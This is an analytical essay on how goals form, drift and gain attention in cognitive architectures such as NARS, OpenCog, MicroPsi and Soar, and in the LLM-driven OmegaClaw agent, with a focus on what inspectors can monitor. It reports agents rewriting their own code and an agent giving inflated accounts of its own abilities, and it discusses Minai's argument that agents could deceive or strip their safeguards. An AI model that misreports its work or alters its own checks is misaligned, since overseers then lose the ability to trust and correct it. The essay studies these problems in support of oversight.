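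Wang's second suggestion is to stop a potentially dangerous goal from becoming dominant rather than to stop it from forming. The discussion section of his conference paper *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012), quoted at length in a forum post titled *[link] Pei Wang*, responds to Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems with almost any goals will tend to derive certain others, including protecting themselves and acquiring resources. Wang agrees that a system is very likely to derive these. He adds that people also have goals that would be dangerous if pursued at all costs, and that other goals usually keep these in check.

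Finding "acquire more water" in the robot's memory wouldn't be alarming in itself. An inspector would also need to know how strongly the robot desired it compared with its other goals, and how quickly that might change. Wang says in *The self-organization of goals* that the dominant goals at a given moment need not be the original ones and won't stay dominant forever.

### Means and final ends

In a dialogue with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, an organization concerned with the risks of AI, Wang said that people could not make an AGI safe by giving it a carefully designed goal system, because the goals it actively pursued would keep changing with experience. Readers of the forum LessWrong objected that Wang had conflated two kinds of goal. One commenter replied that Muehlhauser distinguished instrumental goals from ultimate ones and Wang did not. An instrumental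 goal is a means to something else, such as catching a train to get to a wedding. An ultimate, or final, goal is one that the system pursues for its own sake.

The distinction matters because a change of means is often harmless. A traveler who takes a bus because the trains are on strike hasn't changed her goals. If the garden robot's final goal stays fixed and everything else is only a means, all the changes described so far might be ordinary changes of plan. The commenter later found Wang's division into original and derived goals, but doubted that it was the same idea. The doubt is justified because "derived" describes where a goal came from, and a goal that began as a means may no longer be one.

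The commenter's distinction is hard to apply to NARS because, on Wang's definition, a desire value reflects all the system's current goals together. If these include a derived goal, that goal also affects how much the system desires other events. For example, a system that first desired a full barrel for the sake of the tomatoes can come to desire a new length of gutter because it would help fill the barrel.

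The commenters' objection therefore works better as a proposal for a different design than as a criticism of Wang's description of NARS. Herd, Read and colleagues examine such a design in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*. They call it "motivation drift" when something that predicts a reward becomes a goal in its own right, as money does for many people. The obvious remedy is to fix the agent's goals permanently and make it work through the whole chain from action to final goal each time.

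This remedy worsens another problem, which Herd and colleagues call representation drift. The agent keeps learning, so its understanding of the words or concepts in its fixed goal may shift. An agent with the fixed goal of human happiness might begin by helping people in conventional ways, then come to interpret happiness differently and decide that it could achieve more by forcibly giving them heroin.

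A goal that a system has come to value for its own sake can protect its behavior from changes in the beliefs that first led to the goal. Herd and colleagues borrow the example of a Christian who first helped the poor because of his religion, came to value helping them directly, and still believes in it after losing his faith. Similarly, a robot that had come to value moist soil directly would keep watering even if it formed a strange new idea of plant health. That would be good only if the old habit were better than the new idea.

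The evidence on both sides is mostly reasoning and comparison with people, and Herd and colleagues don't measure how often either kind of drift occurs. But their analysis implies that a fixed final goal wouldn't settle the matter, because an inspector who found the goal unchanged would still have to find out how the agent now understood it.

### Goertzel's "initial seeds"

Goertzel, OpenCog's designer, expected his own system to depart from its given goals, for a different reason. In a 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he describes the goals that programmers supply as "initial seeds" around which the system forms its goals. He offers a first list of eight, including joy, growth, choice, novelty, human fulfillment and the system's own preservation. Programmers would write most of them in ordinary language and tell the system not to fix on the exact words. He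 says such a goal is meant to point the system's development in a general direction, not to direct it precisely as a temperature setting directs a thermostat.

Goertzel's clearest example is novelty. A programmer might define it with a mathematical formula covering all the system's recent observations, actions and thoughts. Calculating the full formula could take far too long, so the system would develop quicker estimates for different situations. Goertzel says these estimates would become the goals the system actually pursues.

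Suppose an OpenCog robot in a library estimates novelty by counting book titles it hasn't seen in the past week. It might spend its days in a storeroom where staff keep reshuffling the same thousand books. The care-home robot described earlier also used a poor measure, the share of smiling faces, but its programmer chose that measure and a reviewer could read it on the first day. The library robot made up its own measure, perhaps months after anyone last reviewed its goals, and might use a different one in the reading room.

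The system could in principle notice that an estimate was poor and improve it. Goertzel points out that the estimates themselves affect how much effort the system puts into improving them. A poor estimate of novelty might lead the system to believe both that it is experiencing novelty and that it would gain nothing by estimating novelty better. Programmers could force the system to spend a fixed amount of effort on improvement, but its existing subgoals would still influence how it used that effort.

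OpenCog would depart from its goals less directly as well. Besides pursuing goals, it also does what Goertzel calls background processing, learning new things and forgetting unimportant ones without any particular goal. He expects the resulting knowledge to sometimes lead the system in unpredictable directions, including to reinterpreting its top-level goals. He would even consider letting it change them outright, because he thinks a highly advanced mind stuck with goals from much more primitive minds might develop a contorted psychology from constantly working around them.

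Goertzel sees the same flexibility as the system's best chance of learning human values, which are too complicated for anyone to write down. By living and working with people, it would learn subgoals that fit human nature and the culture around it. He expects its values to end up roughly human, but more consistent because it uses probability. His argument has the same weakness as Wang's similar reply about experience, since the outcome depends on what the system happens to learn.

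It is also a prediction about a system that was only partly built, and Goertzel acknowledges that the goals he lists closely match his own values. His account of how approximations replace the original goals depends less on optimism. Any system that can't calculate its goal exactly has to use an estimate, and its behavior will follow that estimate.

### The general argument in *Bounded Alignment*

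Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, makes a similar argument about generally intelligent agents of every kind. He argues that a user can state the ultimate goal, but the agent has to work out the subgoals and the means as events unfold, because the purpose of having it is to spare people that work. For example, a restaurant that had to approve a robot waiter's every step would be better off without the robot.

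Minai lists thirteen attributes that such an agent needs, including autonomy, creativity, pursuit of goals it generates itself and lifelong learning. He argues that these attributes would also allow it to deceive, disobey and cause harm. Its "factory settings" for good behavior might fade as it learned, or the agent might deliberately remove them. He concludes that perfect alignment with human wishes is impossible in principle, and that people can expect at most "bounded alignment", in which an agent's behavior is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. He says people already accept this standard for other people and for trained animals.

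The weakest premise of his position paper is that a useful agent, even a robot waiter or nursing-home attendant, needs all thirteen attributes. A restaurant might be satisfied with a waiter that could learn new menus and regular customers' names but change nothing else about itself. The manufacturer could test that waiter once and expect the results to hold for longer than they would for a waiter that could change more of itself. The argument is stronger for agents that must handle unfamiliar situations for years without supervision, which is the kind that the designers of OpenCog and NARS hope to build.

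If Minai is right, learned systems also derive goals that depart from those they were given, so the problem doesn't count against explicit goals in particular. It does weaken one argument for them, because inspectors would learn less about an agent each year from a list of its original goals.

### Reading the derived goals

However, NARS stores derived goals in the same format as given ones, so an inspector can read them too. When the robot derives the goal of having a full barrel, an entry for that goal appears in its memory, and the gardener can look it up.

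The design supports this objection. *The Conceptual Design of OpenNARS 3.1.0* (Wang, Hammer and colleagues, 2020) describes a system in which each concept that corresponds to a statement has a table of beliefs and a table of desires. When the system merges two desire values, it keeps the originals because the merged value doesn't contain all their information. An inspector could therefore see that several pieces of evidence had contributed to the desire for a full barrel, even where the merged pair of numbers didn't show this.

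She would have a great deal to read, however. Each inference step in OpenNARS takes time on the order of milliseconds. At ten milliseconds a step, a robot would take more than eight million steps a day, and although many of those would produce no goals, she couldn't review the rest by hand. The system also removes low-priority items when their storage is full, so an entry that she read in the morning might be gone by the afternoon. (How much of the path back to the given goal survives is a separate matter.)

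Some entries may not be in words. Wang and colleagues allow a term to be an internal identifier that the system can't directly communicate to others. The robot might form such a term for a pattern of leaf color and soil temperature that gardeners have no name for. If it then derived a goal from that term, the inspector would find the goal but not know what it meant.

The hardest cases are goals that she can find and understand. "The soil is moist" is an ordinary goal for a garden robot. To recognize it as a mistake in the second bed, she would need to know that heavy soil holds water and that the roots were starting to rot. The fault is in the belief that led to the goal, and she can detect it only if she knows more about that bed than the robot does. On the first day, the goal and the faulty belief might not exist yet.

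A program could do part of the work for her by reading the desire tables continuously and alerting her whenever the robot came close to pursuing a goal that mentioned the gas valve or the neighbor's garden. The alert could arrive before the robot acted, which would be an advantage of explicit goals. But someone has to decide in advance which goals should trigger an alert, and the gardener would have had no reason to include moist soil.

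## How attention decides which goals affect behavior

By midsummer the garden robot might hold hundreds of goals, and it can't work on all of them at once. Each architecture therefore has some way to allocate attention among them. A goal that gets no computing time stays in memory, where an inspector can read it, but it doesn't affect what the robot does.

### OpenCog's artificial economy

OpenCog treats importance as money. Ikle’, Pitt and colleagues, in *Economic Attention Networks*, a 2009 conference paper, describe an Atom's short-term and long-term importance as separate currencies, one for processing time and one for a place in memory. Facts, goals and the Atoms that stand for procedures all hold both, so a goal competes with everything else in the AtomSpace. The short-term currency circulates in four steps:

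- When a reasoning or learning program finds an Atom useful, a central fund pays that Atom wages.
- Atoms with enough short-term importance pay rent back to the fund.
- Atoms pass some of their importance along links to related Atoms.
- The Atoms with the most short-term importance form the "attentional focus".

The first two steps change an Atom's short-term importance, s, as follows:

- new s = s − rent + wages
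- rent = R × max(0, ½ log(20s / m))

Here m is the highest recent short-term importance of any Atom, and R is a setting. An Atom whose importance is m/20 or less pays nothing. With natural logarithms, an Atom at m pays about 1.5R, and one at m/2 pays about 1.15R. An important Atom that stops earning wages therefore loses importance in each cycle.

The total amount of short-term importance stays constant unless the control program adds or removes some, so when one Atom gains importance, other Atoms or the central fund must lose it. The care-home robot's goal of pleasing people could drop out of the focus because the robot had become busy with a jammed elevator, even though the goal had not changed.

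The links depend on the robot's past. A link from one Atom to another holds an estimate of how likely the second is to be in the focus when the first is, and OpenCog adjusts this estimate based on how important the two Atoms are at the same time. If one copy of the care-home robot has mostly pleased people by serving tea, and another by playing music, a mention of tea would send importance to the goal in the first copy but might not in the second, even though the goal has the same label and strength in both.

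Chance can also play a part. Ikle’ and colleagues were working with two rules for deciding which Atoms pass on importance. Under one rule, every Atom in the focus does so. Under the other, an Atom does so with this probability:

- P = ½ [tanh(a(s − b)) + 1]

The setting b marks the boundary of the focus, and a controls how sharp the boundary is. An Atom on the boundary has a 50% chance of passing on importance. The chance is 88% when a(s − b) is 1, and 12% when a(s − b) is −1.

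Importance then affects what the system thinks about. Ikle' and colleagues favor choosing each reasoning step with a probability proportional to the short-term importance of the Atoms involved. If the robot had to choose between reasoning about tea, with an importance of 30, and a broken lamp, with an importance of 10, it would choose tea three times out of four. The Atoms used in a step then receive a reward based on how much the step increased the confidence of Atoms in memory. This reward doesn't depend directly on the robot's goals, so reasoning that settles a question unrelated to them could gain more attention than reasoning that makes slow progress toward pleasing people.

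Atoms that are often useful together tend to raise each other's importance, so a robot might keep returning to the subject of tea even if it has no goal Atom about tea. This could be one source of the implicit goals that Goertzel and colleagues expect Hyperon to have. Goertzel describes an intelligent system as a self-organizing network that may produce a goal, pursue it for a time, and then let it fade as another one "bubbles up". An inspector who read only the goal Atoms would miss the robot's interest in tea, but might notice it by looking for Atoms whose importance stayed high for days.

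These equations describe the older OpenCog, whose attention code the project now lists among its "fossils".

### Random selection in NARS

NARS keeps its concepts, tasks and beliefs in data structures called bags, where every item has a priority. It draws items at random, with higher-priority items more likely to come out, whereas an ordinary priority queue always takes the top item next. This lets NARS work on many tasks during the same period at different speeds, without leaving the less urgent ones untouched.

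NARS draws a concept, a task and a belief separately in each cycle. *Self in NARS*, by Wang and colleagues, adds that the system then adjusts the priorities of all three, which changes their odds in later draws.

Suppose the gardener has left a hose running across the path. To act, the robot has to combine the goal of a dry path with the belief that closing the tap keeps the path dry. If it has a 0.2 chance of drawing the right concept, then a 0.5 chance of drawing the goal and a 0.3 chance of drawing the belief, the chance of combining them in any one cycle is 0.03. If those chances stayed the same, the robot would still have about a 5% chance of not having combined them after 100 cycles. At ten milliseconds a cycle, 100 cycles take only a second, but two identical robots could start toward the tap at different times, and one of them might meet the gardener on the way and get a new task.

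An item's priority depends on its quality, past usefulness and relevance to the current situation, as well as on feelings. Concepts with very high or very low desire values get more processing than those with neutral ones. When a goal is mostly satisfied, its priority falls and the priority of the belief that helped satisfy it rises. The system also uses its overall satisfaction to reward items associated with positive feelings and punish those associated with negative ones.

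Wang and colleagues call the result a "pleasure-seeking" tendency and say it could count as a motivation that isn't based on any particular task. A system parameter controls its strength. The tendency influences which goals the robot works on, but an inspector wouldn't find it in the list of goals. Strong feelings also lower the confidence the system requires before it makes a decision, so a robot could act on evidence that would normally be too weak.

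### Two competitions in LIDA

In LIDA, a feeling usually leads to an action only after two competitions. First, the part of the current situation that contains the feeling, called a coalition, has to win the competition for LIDA's broadcast. Then a scheme that fits the broadcast has to win the competition to be the next action.

Suppose a thirsty agent has a glass of water within reach when a phone rings. One coalition contains the thirst and the glass, and another contains the ringing. If the ringing wins the competition for attention, procedural memory retrieves schemes that fit a ringing phone. The scheme for drinking may not enter the second competition, however thirsty the agent is and however well drinking has worked before. If the thirst wins, drinking still has to beat any other scheme that fits, such as fetching a cold drink from the refrigerator.

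The next cycle begins about a tenth of a second later, so losing one competition for attention matters little. A phone that rings for a minute could win several hundred times. McCall and colleagues intend LIDA's motivations to guide learning as well as action, so these competitions may also affect what the agent learns from that minute.

### MicroPsi's modulators

MicroPsi has fewer needs to choose among, but several settings influence the choice. Bach describes them in a paper called *Modeling Motivation in MicroPsi 2*, which appeared in *Artificial General Intelligence* (Bieger, Goertzel and Potapov, 2015), a volume of conference papers. He gives two formulas for each need:

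- urge = |v − c|
- urgency = |v − c| / |v − v₀|

Here v is the target, c is the current level, and v₀ is a critical extreme at which the agent may stop functioning. The agent multiplies each urge by a weight for the importance of that need. Once it finds a way to satisfy the urge, it estimates the strength of the motive from the expected reward, the urgency and the chance of success, divided by the resources needed to carry out the plan.

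Settings called modulators apply to the whole agent. Arousal rises with the combined strength and urgency of the agent's needs, and makes the agent react faster and put more energy into its actions. The resolution level controls how much detail the agent considers. When it is low, the agent acts quickly but may treat different things as the same, so a hungry agent could mistake a poisonous bush for a hazelnut bush. The selection threshold makes it harder for another motive to replace the active one.

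An inspector needs to know which version of the theory a program follows, because the versions differ on how arousal relates to the resolution level. Elkady's 2006 thesis on Dörner's original Psi program, *The Simulation of Action Strategies of Different Personalities*, quotes an account in which high arousal goes with a low resolution level. In Bach's paper, high arousal raises the resolution level, although an urgent motive lowers it.

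### The same drive levels, different actions

Suppose a steam-driven robot needs water and fuel. Both tanks have a target of 1.0 and a critical extreme of 0, and both needs have a weight of 1. The water tank is at 0.50 and the fuel tank at 0.45, which gives an urge of 0.50 for water and 0.55 for fuel. The robot is already on its way to a spring.

When the urge for fuel competes with the active motive, MicroPsi subtracts the selection threshold from the fuel urge and compares the result with the active urge. Here the fuel urge is 0.55 and the active urge is 0.50. At a threshold of 0.10, the result is 0.45, so the robot keeps walking to the spring. At a threshold of 0.02, with both tanks at the same levels as before, the result is 0.53, so the robot turns back to look for hazelnuts to burn.

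The order of events matters too, as the same rule shows when the robot is already looking for fuel:

| Active motive | Threshold | Competitor's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water (0.50) | 0.10 | Fuel: 0.45 | Continues to the spring |
| Water (0.50) | 0.02 | Fuel: 0.53 | Switches to fuel |
| Fuel (0.55) | 0.10 | Water: 0.40 | Continues looking for fuel |
| Fuel (0.55) | 0.02 | Water: 0.48 | Continues looking for fuel |

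At a threshold of 0.10, the robot sticks with whichever motive became active first. To predict what the robot would do next, an inspector would need to know what it was already doing, as well as both drive levels and the threshold.

Two MicroPsi agents with the same drive levels can have different thresholds, even though MicroPsi calculates the threshold partly from the agent's needs. According to Bach, the threshold rises with arousal and with the strength and urgency of the active motive, and falls when the agent's general competence is low. But each modulator also has a baseline, a range and a volatility, which can differ between agents, and a duration, which is the time it takes to return to the baseline. For example, a robot that has just escaped a rockfall might still have a higher threshold than another robot with the same drive levels.

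Elkady explains that a high threshold stops an agent from switching back and forth between motives, but also makes it miss unexpected opportunities and fail to react to unexpected dangers. MicroPsi reduces this problem a little by letting the robot collect hazelnuts it comes across on the way to the spring without changing its active motive, as long as collecting them doesn't interrupt it much.

The goals are therefore only part of what determines the next action. To predict what the steam-driven robot will do, an inspector also needs to know its threshold and its active motive, both of which depend on earlier events. For OpenCog, she needs the importance values and the links that past processing has built up. For NARS, she needs the priorities and the outcome of each random draw.

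### Experiments with Psi agents

In *Should successful agents have Emotions?*, Dörner and Starker tested how much some of these settings matter in the original Psi program, where emotions are patterns in settings such as arousal and resolution level. Twenty simulated agents each controlled a robot on an island, where it had to find water and fuel, avoid damage, and collect as many nuggets as possible. The agents had different "personalities". In some, for example, arousal rose faster as a need grew.

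Dörner and Starker then fixed arousal and resolution level at medium values in the same twenty agents and compared the results. When the settings could vary, the agents broke down less often (t = −7.96) and collected many more nuggets (t = 14.62). A t value compares the difference between two averages with the variation within the groups, and values this far from zero are very unlikely to result from chance. Six of the eight measures differed significantly. The agents with variable settings also handled more objects successfully and visited fewer places. Dörner and Starker mention that Hille generally found the same advantage in 1997 with an earlier version of the program.

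Both groups had the same kinds of needs and the same task, so this is good evidence that attention settings can change behavior when the given goals don't. It is less direct evidence for the water and fuel example, because Dörner and Starker changed two settings together and didn't test the selection threshold separately. The robots' drive levels would also have diverged once they began to behave differently.

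Elkady's thesis comes closer to testing the selection threshold, but its evidence is hard to interpret. He wanted to imitate a human player who kept changing her goals, and writes that he gave the agent very low weights for the selection threshold and the resolution level. The table for that run lists these weights as 0.5 and 0.9, and all its numbers match the table for a different player. He also ran the simulation only once, so he couldn't have isolated the threshold's effect even if the table were correct.

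His repeated runs are more informative. He ran an agent twenty times with the same parameters, and it collected an average of 97.45 nuggets with a standard deviation of 14.38. The number of breakdowns hardly varied, averaging 12.65 with a standard deviation of 0.49. Someone who knew the results of earlier runs could have predicted the number of breakdowns in the next one quite accurately, but not the number of nuggets.

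Ikle’ and colleagues tested whether OpenCog's attention network could store and recall patterns. It generally did about as well as a Hopfield network, a standard kind of memory network, but only when its settings let a whole pattern fit in the attentional focus. They left systematic experiments on attention and reasoning together for future work. No one appears to have published an experiment on NARS or LIDA that keeps the goals fixed and varies only the attention settings.

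### Replaying a run and predicting one

Designers can reply that a developer could log attention values, since they are numbers too. OpenCog stores an Atom's importance beside its truth value, and MicroPsi's selection threshold is a single number.

Programs usually produce "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. If a developer saves a program's complete memory, its seed and every later input, she should be able to run it again and get the same actions, even when it selects at random. She doesn't need a separate history of earlier events, because the saved memory already contains their effects.

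Wang and colleagues write that the way NARS processes a task is "usually neither predictable nor repeatable accurately", because its surroundings and internal state keep changing. In ordinary use, if the gardener gives the robot the same task next week, it will have new beliefs and different priorities. The developer could still restore last week's copy in a simulator. To repeat the run, she needs a record of the cycle in which each input arrived, because an input that arrives a few cycles later could coincide with a different task. In LIDA, where most processes run at the same time, she may also need a record of the order in which they finished.

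Such a replay would be useful after an accident. Suppose the steam-driven robot reached the spring but ran out of fuel on the way back. An investigator could replay the trip, find that the threshold was 0.10 when the fuel tank reached 0.45, and rerun it at 0.02. If the robot now turned back in time, she would know that the threshold had affected that trip. In a system that selects at random, she should repeat the comparison with many seeds. Changing one value can alter the next draw and everything after it, so a single pair of runs might differ mostly by chance.

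Predicting the trip beforehand is harder because the investigator doesn't know whether there will be a rockfall or hazelnuts on the path, and the program may choose a new random seed each time it starts. She could run a hundred copies with different inputs and seeds and count how many go to the spring first. If 80 did, she would have a useful estimate, as long as the simulated island was realistic.

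However, she would get that estimate by running the program, not by reading its goals. A developer can also save a neural network's weights, inputs and seed, then replay it or run many copies. An explicit architecture has the advantage of showing labeled values at each step of the replay, such as the urge for fuel and the threshold it failed to reach.

These labels also allow some predictions without simulation. If the selection threshold could never exceed 0.15, a competing urge more than 0.15 stronger than the active one would always replace it. The inspector could predict that a robot walking to the spring with an urge of 0.50 would drop that motive once its urge for fuel passed 0.65, whatever had happened to it earlier. If the urge for fuel were between 0.50 and 0.65, she would need to know the current threshold. A manufacturer could make the robot more predictable by narrowing the threshold's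 range, but this might also make it less capable. Dörner and Starker's agents did much worse when two of their other modulators were fixed.

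## Learned procedures and language models that act on the goals

Once the garden robot has chosen moist soil as its goal, it still has to open the tap, carry the hose to the bed and stop before it soaks the roots. Programmers write some of these procedures, and the architectures can learn others. An inspector who wants to know why the hose ran for an hour needs to be able to read the procedure and to know why the robot learned it, which the procedure itself may not show.

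NARS stores its procedures as beliefs about what each operation leads to, so an inspector reads them the same way as its other beliefs. The other three architectures store procedures differently.

### Programs that MOSES evolves

OpenCog's MOSES, which Moshe Looks developed in his doctoral research, searches for short programs that score well on a test the user supplies. It starts from a simple program and rewrites it in a standard form without redundant parts. It then finds places where the program could vary, for example by swapping "and" for "or" or adding a condition, and treats each as a knob with several settings. An optimization routine tries combinations of settings. MOSES keeps the best programs and starts again from one of them.

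Suppose the care-home robot has a log of 500 occasions when it offered someone tea, including the circumstances and whether the person accepted. From this log, MOSES might produce the rule "offer tea if it is afternoon and there is no visitor, or if the cup is empty". A nurse could read that rule and disagree with it. A rule with forty nested conditions would be much harder to judge, even if each was in plain words. MOSES can penalize long programs, which makes its rules easier to read but may make them fit the log less well.

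The rule doesn't contain the log, the scoring formula or the programs it outscored. If residents accepted tea more often when they had no visitors because staff brought biscuits then, the rule would refer to visitors but not biscuits. A developer might work this out from the log, but not from the rule alone.

The original MOSES is one of OpenCog's "fossils", but evolutionary program learning is still in the plans. Goertzel's 2026 post *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* lists it among the components of PRIMUS, the cognitive architecture that guides much of the work on Hyperon.

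### Schemes in LIDA and weighted links in MicroPsi

After acting, a LIDA agent can form a new scheme whose context is what it attended to beforehand and whose result is what it attended to afterward. If the agent presses an elevator button just as a nurse swipes her card, it may learn that pressing the button opens the doors. The scheme is easy to read, but it leaves out the card because the agent wasn't attending to the card. Later successes raise the scheme's base-level activation, and disuse lowers it. An inspector who finds a high activation can tell that the scheme has worked well in the past, but the scheme doesn't record the occasions when it worked.

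After LIDA selects a scheme like "grasp the cup", a separate sensory-motor memory turns it into a series of motor commands, working with quantities such as position and force.

MicroPsi stores what the agent perceives, plans and does in a single network of nodes with weighted links. Some links mean "comes next" and others "is part of", so a routine is a chain of nodes. For the steam-driven robot, one chain might run from a dead tree to a slope, a hazelnut bush and finally a full fuel tank. When the robot satisfies a need, MicroPsi strengthens the links between the steps that came shortly before. Links the robot doesn't use get weaker.

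A developer can follow this chain if its nodes have names. Nodes that the robot formed itself from camera images would be harder to follow, since nobody named them. The weights also combine many trips, so a strong link to the hazelnut bush could come from twenty ordinary trips or from a few recent ones when the tank was nearly empty. The memory of the separate trips fades as their links weaken.

### Two kinds of learning in Soar

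Soar, an architecture that John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began developing in the early 1980s, is a useful comparison because a single Soar agent can learn both readable rules and bare numbers.

Soar learns rules by chunking. When its existing rules don't determine what to do next, it sets up a subproblem. Once it solves that, it traces back through the steps to find which facts about the original situation the solution depended on. It then writes a new rule with those facts as conditions, so the next time they hold, the rule applies immediately.

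For example, a delivery robot that finds a corridor blocked might work out a detour and learn a rule to take the stairs when the corridor is blocked, the stairs are free and the parcel weighs less than five kilograms. A reader can see from the conditions that the parcel's weight mattered and its color did not, but she can't see why the limit is five kilograms, because the rule leaves out the intermediate steps. Recent versions of Soar can record how a rule formed, but a developer has to turn on the recording beforehand.

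Reinforcement learning in Soar works on numerical preferences. A rule might give the stairs a preference of v whenever the corridor is blocked. After each attempt, Soar adjusts that number:

- new v = v + α(r + γv′ − v)

Here r is the reward, v′ is the preference for the next action, γ is the weight given to v′, and α sets the size of the adjustment. If the delivery ends at the stairs, there is no next action and the formula reduces to v + α(r − v).

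With α at 0.3 and v starting at 0, three successful deliveries with a reward of 1 raise v to 0.30, 0.51 and then 0.66. If the robot then drops a parcel and gets a reward of −1, v falls to 0.16. A second robot that had one success and then two deliveries with no reward would have a v of 0.15. The two robots would have almost the same preference for the stairs, although only the first had ever dropped a parcel. An inspector can read when each preference applies and how strong it is, but she can't tell from its strength whether the robot has dropped a parcel.

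### OmegaClaw

The learned parts in these examples are small enough that a patient developer could examine most of them one at a time. OmegaClaw, SingularityNET's experimental agent program, uses a large language model to choose its actions.

Goertzel writes in *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* (2026) that OmegaClaw began when he challenged Patrick Hammer to improve on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model carry out tasks on a computer. Hammer, who had also worked on OpenNARS, wrote the first version in a couple of hundred lines of MeTTa, the Hyperon project's own language, designed for programs that modify themselves. OmegaClaw adds symbolic memory in the AtomSpace and two formal reasoning engines, PLN and one that uses NAL, the logic behind NARS.

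In the README for the *OmegaClaw Core* code repository, ASI Alliance claims that its agent manages its own goals and provides "auditable proof trails" for its reasoning. The core is about 200 lines long, short enough to read in an afternoon, but it depends on a lot of other code. In one public copy of the repository, about 76% of the code is Python and about 16% is MeTTa.

*Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, a developer guide from the company Fetch.ai, gives enough detail to follow one cycle. Suppose a user asks for the latest news about quantum computing.

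| Step | What happens | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|
| Wake | The message arrives and starts the loop | The message and the loop's settings |
| Build the prompt | The program puts together a list of skills, recent history and the results of the last skills used | All of it, as text |
| Choose | The language model selects a skill and writes its input, such as a search for "quantum computing news" | The model's output, but not how the network produced it |
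| Act | MeTTa passes the input to Python code, which contacts a search service | The local code, the request and the reply |
| Reason, if the model asks for it | NAL or PLN combines the statements it receives | The statements and the rules, but not why the model chose those statements |
| Continue | The results go into the next prompt | All of it, as text |

By default, the agent can take up to fifty turns after a new message, one second apart. When idle, it wakes every ten minutes for one more turn.

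The choice in the third row turns a request into an action. Researchers have some methods for examining the inside of a language model, but these methods require access to its weights. An OmegaClaw user who connects to a commercial model over the internet doesn't have that access. OmegaClaw also supports running a model on the user's own machine, which at least gives the user the weights.

For the second row, the prompt includes only the last 30,000 characters of the history by default, or about 5,000 English words. An inspector could still read a request from early in a long conversation in the history file, but the excerpt in the prompt would no longer include it. The request could still affect the agent's actions if a memory search retrieved it. These searches return twenty items by default.

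### Valid reasoning from the model's premises

The NAL and PLN engines are the best support for the developers' claim about proof trails, because a person can check each inference against a published rule. However, the guide describes the language model as orchestrating both engines, so a trail can start from a premise that the model got wrong even if every inference in it is valid.

Suppose a user asks whether to move an outdoor party, and the language model passes NAL the beliefs that dark clouds lead to rain and that rain leads to a ruined party. If both have a frequency and confidence of 0.9, plain deduction gives "dark clouds lead to a ruined party" an expectation of 0.70. If the first belief has a frequency of 0.6 instead, the expectation drops to 0.52, close to a coin toss. Both derivations follow the rule exactly. To decide which answer to trust, an inspector would have to find out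 where the 0.9 or the 0.6 came from. If the language model supplied it, the proof trail would not show how, because the trail starts only once NAL has the beliefs.

One of the skills in the Fetch.ai guide has a similar problem with a word. It calculates up to fourteen standard indicators from share prices, and a few lines of code turn them into advice. The code returns "BUY" if an indicator is higher than it was last time and "SELL" if it is lower. Anyone who reads the code can see that "BUY" means only that a number went up, but the language model receives the word and the two numbers without the rule. As with a goal's name, the word can affect what happens once a language model reads it, in this case the advice the user gets about her savings.

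### Misread requests and broken code

In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a mid-2026 episode of his podcast, Liron Shapira asked Goertzel when his own projects would have to give up some capability for better alignment. Goertzel replied that they had not reached that point, but that early experiments were already going wrong in small ways. An OmegaClaw agent sometimes completely misinterprets a request and does the wrong thing. Occasionally, an agent changes its own code and stops working. He gave no figures on how often either happens, and he said the agents were not smart enough to be dangerous, except by helping people do dumb things, as language models already can.

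An agent used to edit its main program while it ran. The developers have since changed this, so an agent now makes a clone and tries the edit there first. This should catch an edit that stops the program, because the clone will stop too. It is less likely to catch a misread request, because a clone that does the wrong thing without stopping would pass unless someone also tested what it did.

Self-modification can also quickly make an inspection out of date, even if the reviewer has read all 200 lines of the core. ASI Alliance warns in its disclaimer that an agent with enough permissions can modify its skills, memory and operating logic as it runs. Readable code helps because comparing two versions of a file would show every changed line. Finding the equivalent change in a retrained network is far harder. But if a language model proposed the edit, the comparison would not show why the model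 proposed it.

### What one agent reported about itself

The first OmegaClaw agent, Max Botnick, runs on SingularityNET's internal chat server. Hammer asked it to audit its beliefs about itself, and it recorded seven. A colleague, Kevin, then challenged them, and several turned out to be inflated in ways the agent's own audit had missed. It isn't clear how many, because Goertzel reports five of the seven but also quotes a later message in which Max said Kevin had caught two.

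Goertzel used language models to write a mathematical paper on honesty, and Max objected that it assumed an agent could detect its own faults. Goertzel agreed and added a theorem about scheduled audits. It limits an agent's total dishonesty to a fraction with the denominator λθ − B, where λ is the penalty for dishonesty, θ is the share of hidden faults that the audits expose, and B is a cost of honest repair. The limit holds only if λθ is greater than B. At a θ of 0.286, the penalty would have to be more than 3.5 times B. At a θ of 0, no penalty would be large enough, because the agent can't avoid faults it never detects.

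The 0.286 in Max's message is two divided by seven. But θ is the share of the faults found, so the divisor should be the number of inflated beliefs. If five were inflated and Kevin found two, θ would be 0.4, and if he found all five, it would be 1. Goertzel was impressed that the agent had connected the theorem to an episode from its own past, but the agent used the wrong divisor to calculate θ.

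The episode supports keeping symbolic records but also supports not relying on them. Kevin could challenge the beliefs one by one because the agent had written them down, but several were false. Max was also wrong about simpler things. It reported that it could read local PDF files but could not open Google Drive links. It then failed to read an uploaded PDF and, after Goertzel pressed it, opened the link.

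In his subtitle, Goertzel says the agent "Reprogrammed Itself Accordingly". A few days after the discussion, Max sent a message listing several audit modules it had built, but noting that they were not yet running in its continuous loop. At that stage, the modules had no effect on the agent's behavior. Goertzel doesn't describe anyone else testing them.

### The goal system planned for the end of summer

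The README describes an agent "managing its own goals", but Goertzel told Shapira that OmegaClaw had no sophisticated goal system yet. Both could be true if an agent's goals are mostly memory entries that the language model writes and later reads back. Goertzel expected the new system, with compassion and benefit to others among its goals, to be in place by the end of the summer and experiments on alignment to begin in the fall.

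As of early October 2026, SingularityNET does not appear to have announced that the system is running, and no measurements of it seem to be public. Goertzel's summer posts describe work in progress. In *Goals That Grow Back*, he reports that he and a group of agents had been working on how they focus on and update their goals, and he proposes experiments, which he had not yet run, on whether a deleted goal returns. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, written shortly afterward, he acknowledges that his team lacks the tests it would need to judge whether a new component improves an agent. The design that Mikeda and Goertzel proposed for chat agents in June may be related to the planned system, but it is also a proposal.

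The most relevant part of the plan is what Goertzel calls a Context Frame. It would store a task's goals, plans, evidence and budget outside the language model's context window, which is the text the model can take in at one time. An early request would then remain available after it fell outside the last 30,000 characters of a conversation, and the goal would be easier to find. Whether the goal also gained influence would depend on how the program used the frame. If the program only copied the frame into the prompt, the language model would still make the choice.

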